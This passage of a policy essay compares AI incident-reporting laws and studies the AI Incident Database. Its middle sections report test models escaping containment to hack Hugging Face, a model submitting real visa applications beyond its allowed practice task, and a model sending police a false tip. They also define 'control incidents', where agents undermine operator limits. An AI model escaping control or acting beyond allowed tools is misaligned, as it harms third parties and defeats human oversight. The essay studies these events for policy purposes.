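New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, tied to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that Illinois has a similar framework. With a common definition, companies don't have to classify one event separately under several state laws, but an event outside California's wording will probably fall outside New York's too.

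Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to how New York's law chooses which systems to cover. The law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, but a cheaper model may be just as dangerous if someone gives it tools and lets it act unsupervised. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the developer can't see what happens next, so the people who run the model are the most likely to notice an incident. Matias and Zhang would base the duty to report on a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and would collect reports from everyone involved in supplying it.

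### Two state laws on discrimination and distress

Colorado passed the law with the most direct duty to report unfair treatment. The 2024 AI act would have required a company to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. Developers would also have had to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general and their customers.

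The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before any company had to file a report. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them. It won't require companies to report discrimination to the attorney general, so individuals may learn more about their own cases, but no official will hold the reports that could reveal a pattern across employers.

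The original duty to report discrimination began when a company discovered it, so a company that never compared its results for men and women would have had nothing to report. Without a requirement to measure, such a duty would mainly burden the companies that check. The 2024 act partly dealt with this by also requiring yearly impact assessments, and any replacement would need to address the same weakness.

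California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must file an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention with the number of times they referred users to a crisis service and a description of their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must contain no personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

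These reports contain statistics, not accounts of individual incidents. An operator does not have to report a death, or a conversation in which its chatbot encouraged one. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at recognising distress. The figures would be more useful if operators also had to publish how many people used the product and how often checks found that the chatbot had responded badly. Still, a yearly number from every operator would be an improvement, since Mengesha and colleagues had to base their estimate of harmful conversations on figures that one company chose to release.

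### The Hugging Face breach

The first serious test of California's narrow definition came within months, in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials concluded that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

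Their conclusion fits the wording. The models were clearly outside their developer's control, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the third part did not apply. There was also no catastrophe. The fourth part might have applied if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk, but breaking into another company is different from deceiving their developer.

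Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard the result was poor, because the event was the kind of evidence legislators lacked, and they learned of it only because OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blames the governor's veto of SB 1047, an earlier and stronger bill.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers to monitor them for serious incidents. But OpenAI would count as serious incidents only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

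This wording fits the Hugging Face breach much better than it fits other escapes. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had been told to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and found that nobody had compromised its systems. OpenAI's amendment would probably exclude this incident, because the model neither broke through security controls nor exposed confidential information. Yet the failure is similar, because in both cases a model under test acted on the outside world when it should have stayed in a test environment.

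GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research organisation, proposes broader changes that would make near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or a company's internal use. Serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failure, and share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

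The European duty did better, since OpenAI notified the authorities of the breach. But Article 3(49) may not have required the company to do so, because a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the four outcomes, such as serious property damage or a breach of data protection law. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills some of this gap by asking companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. GovAI also considers it a weakness that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after a report, or require developers to share their lessons routinely.

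A state may not learn of an incident that falls below its reporting threshold, but it can still punish the company responsible. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to disclose the incident but still faced a lawsuit over it, and other companies will notice this when they decide whether to disclose their own.

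### The federal process begun in October 2026

The US government began building its own system soon after Anthropic's disclosures. Hoefer recounts that a White House task force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents.

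The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Misbehavior does not qualify if it happens mainly because an attacker has manipulated the agent, since the agencies want to separate systems that cross a boundary by themselves from those that somebody has turned against their operator.

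This definition would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications. It covers far more cases where harm has not happened than SB 53's definition does, but no more types of harm. Neither a hiring tool that rejects women nor a chatbot that deepens a user's despair is a control incident. The hiring tool is usually doing the job its operator gave it, and the chatbot may be answering messages as the company intended.

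Companies following the practices would also preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, and look for root causes. Hoefer describes another event that shows why logs matter. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, as the EU's does, would not have started until late September. To shorten the delay before detection, a law would have to require companies to monitor their models as well as report incidents.

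### Three cases under each rule

The table compares how each rule treats three hypothetical cases: a hiring tool systematically rejects women at many employers, a teenager dies by suicide after months of confiding in a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a model under test breaks into another company, as happened at Hugging Face. The table assumes that each event falls within the jurisdiction concerned and that the rule is in force.

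| Rule | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot suicide | Break-in by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes | Probably not | No |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Only if such a model led to the discrimination | Yes, if the model contributed | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | No, according to California officials |
| California SB 243 | No | No, only yearly totals | No |
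| Colorado's 2024 act, now replaced | Yes | No | No |
| Federal practices, voluntary | No | No | Yes |

The suicide column is the most surprising, because a death may fall outside both laws. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system in the EU, and under SB 53 a single death counts only if it results from a loss of control, stolen or altered weights, or a catastrophe. SB 53 is more about catastrophe than physical safety, and treating the two as the same would overstate how much bodily harm it covers.

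The EU's duty on general-purpose models is the most likely to cover such a case, but it depends on whether the model caused the harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the deaths in the American lawsuits. A company that believes its model did not contribute to a death will conclude that it has no serious incident to report, and the authorities may not hear of the death until the family sues. A rule could avoid this by requiring companies to report any credible allegation they receive, before the cause is settled. The AIID already records incidents on the basis of allegations, and companies would find such a rule easier to accept because the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

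### Governments that left bias out

Some governments have decided that their AI safety bodies should not work on bias. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It said this would let the institute concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child abuse.

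The United States made a similar change that June, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on national security risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The next month, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The stated aim was to protect free speech and keep AI systems free of ideological bias.

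The British argument for specialisation is reasonable if another public body investigates biased systems and has the technical staff to do it. Equality and data protection regulators have the legal powers, but the government's best AI testers work at the institute. The American reason goes further, because the administration regards some earlier work on fairness as itself politically biased. Editors face similar disputes about values, but the administration can settle this one by changing an agency's instructions.

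These decisions affect the new federal process because NIST is one of the three agencies due to receive reports. NIST could probably analyse reports of discrimination well, since it ran the 2019 tests of bias in face recognition, but companies are not asked to send them. In the EU, the authority that receives a report of discrimination must inform the bodies responsible for fundamental rights.

### Narrow duties, with broader reporting beneath them

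The best argument for a narrow compulsory duty is legal certainty, because a company can face a fine for failing to report. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the EU's definition has drawn broad industry criticism because many of its terms are vague or undefined. Vague terms can also help companies avoid reporting, and so can badly drafted exceptions. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not disclose them even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

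A precisely worded reporting law can cover any type of harm. American employment regulators, for example, have long treated it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. A law could require the provider of a hiring tool to report whenever the tool fell below that ratio over a set number of applicants. Reporting a measurement is easier for a company than admitting to unlawful discrimination, and lawyers could argue about fairness afterwards. Like any threshold, the rule would miss some unfairness and catch some differences that have a good explanation. Companies would need data on applicants' sex or ethnicity to make the calculation. The Digital Omnibus has made this somewhat easier in Europe by allowing more companies to process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

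Regulators' limited capacity is a stronger reason to keep the compulsory part small. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care occur up to 300 times as often as harm. If every AI company had to report every near miss, regulators would struggle to find the urgent reports. The danger is smaller with frontier developers, because there are few of them and they have large technical teams. GovAI's proposal to make their near misses reportable is therefore more practical than applying the same rule to every business that uses a chatbot.

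A broader voluntary tier can collect much of what the compulsory tier leaves out, and older industries already combine the two. Wei and Heim find that compulsory reports generally concern severe harm, while schemes for near misses tend to be voluntary. It is widely agreed that these schemes should not punish people for reporting their own near misses. Wei and Heim mention one estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the main American database for problems with drugs and medical devices. Patients and doctors can also report to it, so it receives accounts that manufacturers would not have written.

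For AI, the compulsory tier might cover deaths, serious injuries, losses of control, and measured discrimination above a stated level. A confidential voluntary tier could cover near misses and less certain cases. Below both, public archives would accept any documented harm, including distress. A company would then know exactly what it had to report, and the archives could still record an account of months of worsening delusions.

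Voluntary reporting will not fill the lower tiers, as the poor take-up of the American railways' near-miss scheme showed. Members of the public are unlikely to make up the difference by writing to a government agency. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Users harmed by a chatbot will probably complain to the company that runs it. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. Other countries could do the same and also require companies to publish yearly totals of complaints by type of harm. These complaints would capture distress, which users notice, better than discrimination, which they often can't see. Detecting discrimination would depend mainly on regular measurement.

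Companies also need some assurance about what happens after they report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of a failure is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next one. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and honestly. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying conduct, or a company could escape liability for a serious failure by being the first to describe it. Under such a rule, California could still have sued OpenAI over the breach, but it would have had to prove its case without using the company's own report.

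## What people use failure records for

A company's report to a regulator or an editor's entry in an archive can prevent harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it. In 2020 McGregor expected the AIID's readers to be product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. Later studies have instead mostly observed students, developers taking part in experiments, and academics who use the archive to examine how companies behave. These studies give only a partial picture of what the records are good for, but they show that the scope a record needs depends on how it is used.

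### Learning to foresee failures

People who build AI systems often fail to imagine how a product could hurt someone, especially if they have never seen a similar product fail. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) tried using the database to teach students in a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University to anticipate such harms. In one 80-minute class, each student looked through ten incidents, picked one, and noted who was responsible, whom it harmed and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then searched the news for an incident missing from the database and submitted it.

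Thirty-six students answered at least one of two questionnaires, given before and after the class, and 30 answered both. Two-thirds said that working with the archive had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. Most expected to use the archive again at least occasionally. Before the class, students had mainly heard about promising uses of AI from their courses and about worrying ones from social media or personal experience, so the archive probably filled a gap in their education.

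It also changed which values students considered most urgent. Before the class, they most often chose fairness and safety. Afterwards, more chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect this was because students read about many self-driving car accidents and saw that wrongdoers seldom faced serious consequences. If so, the mix of cases in an archive affects what its readers worry about, even when its definition of harm is broad. A teacher who wants students to take discrimination seriously may need to choose the incidents rather than let students browse.

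The study had no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The questionnaires also collected students' opinions and did not test whether the students had become better at predicting failures.

An experiment at Google came closer to testing that. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool that appears beside the window where a developer writes a prompt, the instructions for a language model. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AIID and shows the headlines of the most similar ones. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, whom the product could affect and what harm it could do.

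Forty-two Google employees took part, including engineers, product managers and linguists. Each had ten minutes to list the harms that a program for summarising emails might cause. They then practised on a second product with one of three aids: the full tool, a simpler version, or a document that combined existing guidance on foreseeing harm. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, they all listed the harms of a program for summarising articles, without help. Those who had used the full tool listed an average of 2.4 more harms than at the start, those who had used the simpler version listed three more, and those who had used the document listed slightly fewer.

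Seven experts, including four of the study's authors, rated how likely and how severe each harm was. The average ratings did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence that the extra harms were as serious as the earlier ones, because the experts agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (the average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). The experiment shows that people thought of more harms, but it leaves uncertain whether the extra harms were worth worrying about.

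It is also unclear how much the incidents contributed, because both versions of the tool combined them with the language model's suggestions. Participants rated the panel of incidents lower than the other features. Some said the incidents had little to do with their prompts, or that they had no time to read the articles. While working on a program to detect abusive text, participants often saw a report about bias in software that judges the emotional tone of writing. Some quickly realised that their own program might have the same bias, but others overlooked the report.

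A broad archive can provide such a warning, but the reader still has to see what two products have in common. A one-sentence explanation of the failure would help more than a headline. Writing about the AIID, Paeth and colleagues similarly argue that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as its labels.

### Turning incidents into risk reports

Developers may find an archive more useful if software reads it for them. Many publish their AI models with a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities and limitations. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 461,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only 14% had a section on risks. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of another card's.

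Their tool drafts a risk report for a given model. It searches 2,672 model cards with distinct risk sections and 649 incidents from the AIID for similar models and events. A language model then adapts these risks to the given model, links each to possible uses, and suggests ways to reduce it. The two sources complement each other because model cards mostly describe technical limitations, while the incidents show what happened when people used a system.

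The tool ranks a risk higher if an incident in the archive shows that it has already caused harm. In one example it ranked the disclosure of personal data above the reproduction of bias, because only the privacy risk came from an incident. An archive's scope can therefore influence developers who never visit it. If the archive recorded only physical harm, the tool would treat discrimination as having caused no harm and rank it lower.

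Rao and colleagues tested the reports in two studies. In the first, 50 developers wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot. They did this once with an ordinary model card and once with a RiskRAG report, and 74% preferred the report. All 50 were men living in the United States, which is a poor sample for a question about hiring. The second study asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for media industry tasks. Participants gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously when they had the reports.

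Both studies compared the new reports with ordinary model cards, so they cannot separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of a clearer layout and practical advice. A version of the tool without the incidents would have been a better comparison. The studies found a better email and a more careful choice in an experiment, but they did not show that anyone later released a safer product.

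### Seeing who answers for a harm

An archive of news stories often lacks the technical detail to explain a failure, but it can show how people reacted to one. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025. Since 2023 the archive's editors have labelled reports that contain a public response, hoping companies would explain what went wrong and how they had fixed it.

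The editors had labelled 163 reports covering 48 incidents, but only five were official statements from a company responsible for the system. Most of the others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or described how victims, campaigners and legislators had reacted. No company appeared to have submitted a response itself, and the five official statements lacked the technical detail another developer would need.

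Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which a single organisation had both developed and operated the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had developed or used the system made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with responses. Four-fifths of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding that somebody act.

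One of the fullest examples began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings and pressed the school to do more. The police opened an investigation but had not recovered any of the images. A 14-year-old student who said she was among the victims founded a charity and went to Washington with her mother to campaign for a new law. State politicians promised legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. A record limited to physical safety would omit the episode, because the harm was humiliation and a violation of privacy.

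The study is more reliable as a source of detailed cases than as a measure of how often companies accept responsibility. Editors may have missed a company's response or not labelled it, and the number of reports on an incident often depends on when one volunteer stopped looking. With only 48 incidents, a few more labels could change the percentages considerably.

### What shareholders hear

Shareholders have a financial interest in learning about a company's failures. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used the AIID to check whether listed companies disclose them to shareholders. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the securities regulator from the 12 months after it.

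Only four of the 307 incidents were identifiable in those filings. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident, though on a second look one of these was also identifiable. The filings for another 278 incidents contained only general warnings about the same type of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. Fewer than a third of the general warnings matched both the technology and the harm. A shareholder could therefore read a warning that AI might cause problems without learning that it had already caused some.

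The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure, without relying on keywords, and found nothing they had missed.

The incidents that did appear had mostly cost the company money or led to legal action. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million related to restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI. A record limited to physical harm would have omitted Zillow's loss because it injured nobody.

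The missing incidents are not evidence that companies broke the law. A company's duty to disclose an event depends partly on whether a reasonable investor would likely consider it important, and many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to a business the size of Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 167 of the 307 incidents, so the results reflect very large technology companies more than listed companies in general. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company blogs or investor calls, where companies may have mentioned some of the incidents.

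To match incidents to companies, researchers need records that name the companies involved. Chincholikar and Chawla had to set aside 398 incidents because the archive named only individuals or general groups, such as unidentified scammers, and another 400 because they could not match the organisation with enough confidence. Adding more types of harm to an archive would help this kind of research only if editors also recorded who built and operated the system.

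In both this study and the one on companies' responses, the archive's users were researchers. Neither study covered whether investors, journalists or victims consult it themselves.

### What policy staff want to know

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* provides the most direct evidence of what people in AI policy and risk management want from failure records. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety in companies, governments, charities and universities. Many wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or severe, and which were relevant to their own organisation. They hoped to use the answers to inform government research and advocacy, justify spending on risk management, and update the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

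A hospital that wants to know which harms are relevant to it needs only examples from other hospitals, and an archive can often supply them. Showing that a harm is growing requires a rate, which archives can't provide because they lack exposure data.

Mengesha and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 44 people, 29 of whom they had already consulted. Ninety per cent said there was a need for the project's aims, 80% said they would apply its method, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the work was sound. These answers probably overstate demand, because the researchers were asking about their own proposal, most respondents had already given up time to discuss it, and people who say they would use a method may never do so.

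Collecting more incidents will not produce a rate for every harm. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems when a harm is too private or too widespread for individual reports to capture. This applies to much of the distress linked to chatbots. A survey could ask a random sample of users about dependence, including people who would never contact a journalist or a lawyer. The archive would still help researchers decide what to ask, because its cases describe how dependence developed.

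### Explaining a failure in depth

Root-cause analysis needs a lot of information about a few events, which is almost the opposite of what teaching needs. *From Incidents to Insights* cites a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the company's organisation and culture as well as its technology. He could do this because public investigators had published detailed reports on the crash. Most incidents in the AIID have nothing comparable.

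Transport accidents are easier to investigate in detail because agencies already exist to do it, but other harms can be investigated in detail too. The official inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal gave researchers far better evidence about that case of discrimination than they have about many minor car crashes. An organisation with money for ten investigations a year should choose cases that are serious, likely to recur and possible to document. Excluding discrimination from the start would save money only by ignoring some cases that meet those conditions.

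### Matching the scope to the use

The table shows what each use requires and how counting fairness and wellbeing harms would affect that use. It covers legal enforcement because reporting laws impose requirements that an archive does not.

| Use | What it needs | Lost by omitting fairness and wellbeing harms | Lost by adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing failures | Many kinds of failure, each with a short explanation | Warnings about hiring tools, policing, chatbots and similar products | Some search time, as readers see more irrelevant cases |
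| Estimating rates | A narrow, stable definition of each harm, and exposure data | Any chance of noticing that these harms are growing | Comparability, if analysts put all harms into one total |
| Finding root causes | Technical and organisational detail on fewer events | Faults that first appear as unfair treatment or distress | Depth, if the same investigators must cover more cases |
| Enforcing the law | Thresholds that a company can apply in advance | Reports that could reveal unlawful discrimination or dangerous products | Certainty, if the law leaves terms such as "distress" undefined |
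| Public accountability | The names of responsible organisations and the groups harmed | Cases such as the Dutch scandal and the Westfield images | Some trust, if readers think editors have taken sides |

Most of the losses in the last column depend on how people organise the record. Analysts can filter a well-labelled archive, but they can't recover discrimination cases it never accepted. The exceptions are work that takes skilled people's time, such as editing and investigation, and legal duties, which need precise limits. But a government can keep a legal duty narrow without narrowing the public archive.

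### Whether records prevent repeat failures

The AIID's main purpose is to make failures like those it records less likely, but no published study appears to have measured whether it or any other AI archive has done this. *From Incidents to Insights* acknowledges that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim of helping developers avoid one another's technical mistakes.

Some failures have recurred, and Feffer and colleagues list several pairs. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled a video of Black men as being about primates in 2021. YouTube recommended violent and inappropriate videos to children in 2017, and TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to young users in 2021. Tesla cars on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018, and one hit a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022.

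The later event in each of these pairs happened after the AIID opened, so publishing a failure is not enough to stop it from happening again. But the pairs do not show that the archive is useless. The developers may never have looked at it, or they may have known about the earlier failure and been unable to fix the cause. Successes are also much harder to see, because if a product manager reads about an incident and cancels a feature, there is no new incident to record.

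When an organisation changes after a failure, the archive may not be the cause. Detroit's police adopted stricter rules on facial recognition because Robert Williams sued the city. The AI Incident Database (AIID) helps other police forces learn about those rules, but a researcher would have to ask them whether they had read the entry and changed anything as a result.

A proper test would follow teams building real products. Researchers could randomly give half of them a short set of relevant incidents before release, then record what each team changed and which known failures occurred over the following year. All the teams should get the same general safety advice, to isolate the effect of the incidents. The researchers would also need usage figures to compare the products fairly.

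The same experiment could test how broad the record should be. One group of teams would receive only reports of incidents involving physical harm, and another would receive reports of every type of incident. If the second group prevented more unfair treatment without overlooking more physical dangers, that would be strong evidence for a broad record. If it missed physical dangers that the first group caught, that would be some evidence that a broad record distracts teams from those dangers.

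Record keepers could start with a simple survey of people who search an archive for products like their own. A few months after the search, they could ask whether those people had changed anything and which incident had prompted the change. The answers would come from the most willing users, so they could not show how much harm the archive had prevented. But they would give some idea of which entries people act on, and whether those entries are mostly about crashes, discrimination or distress.
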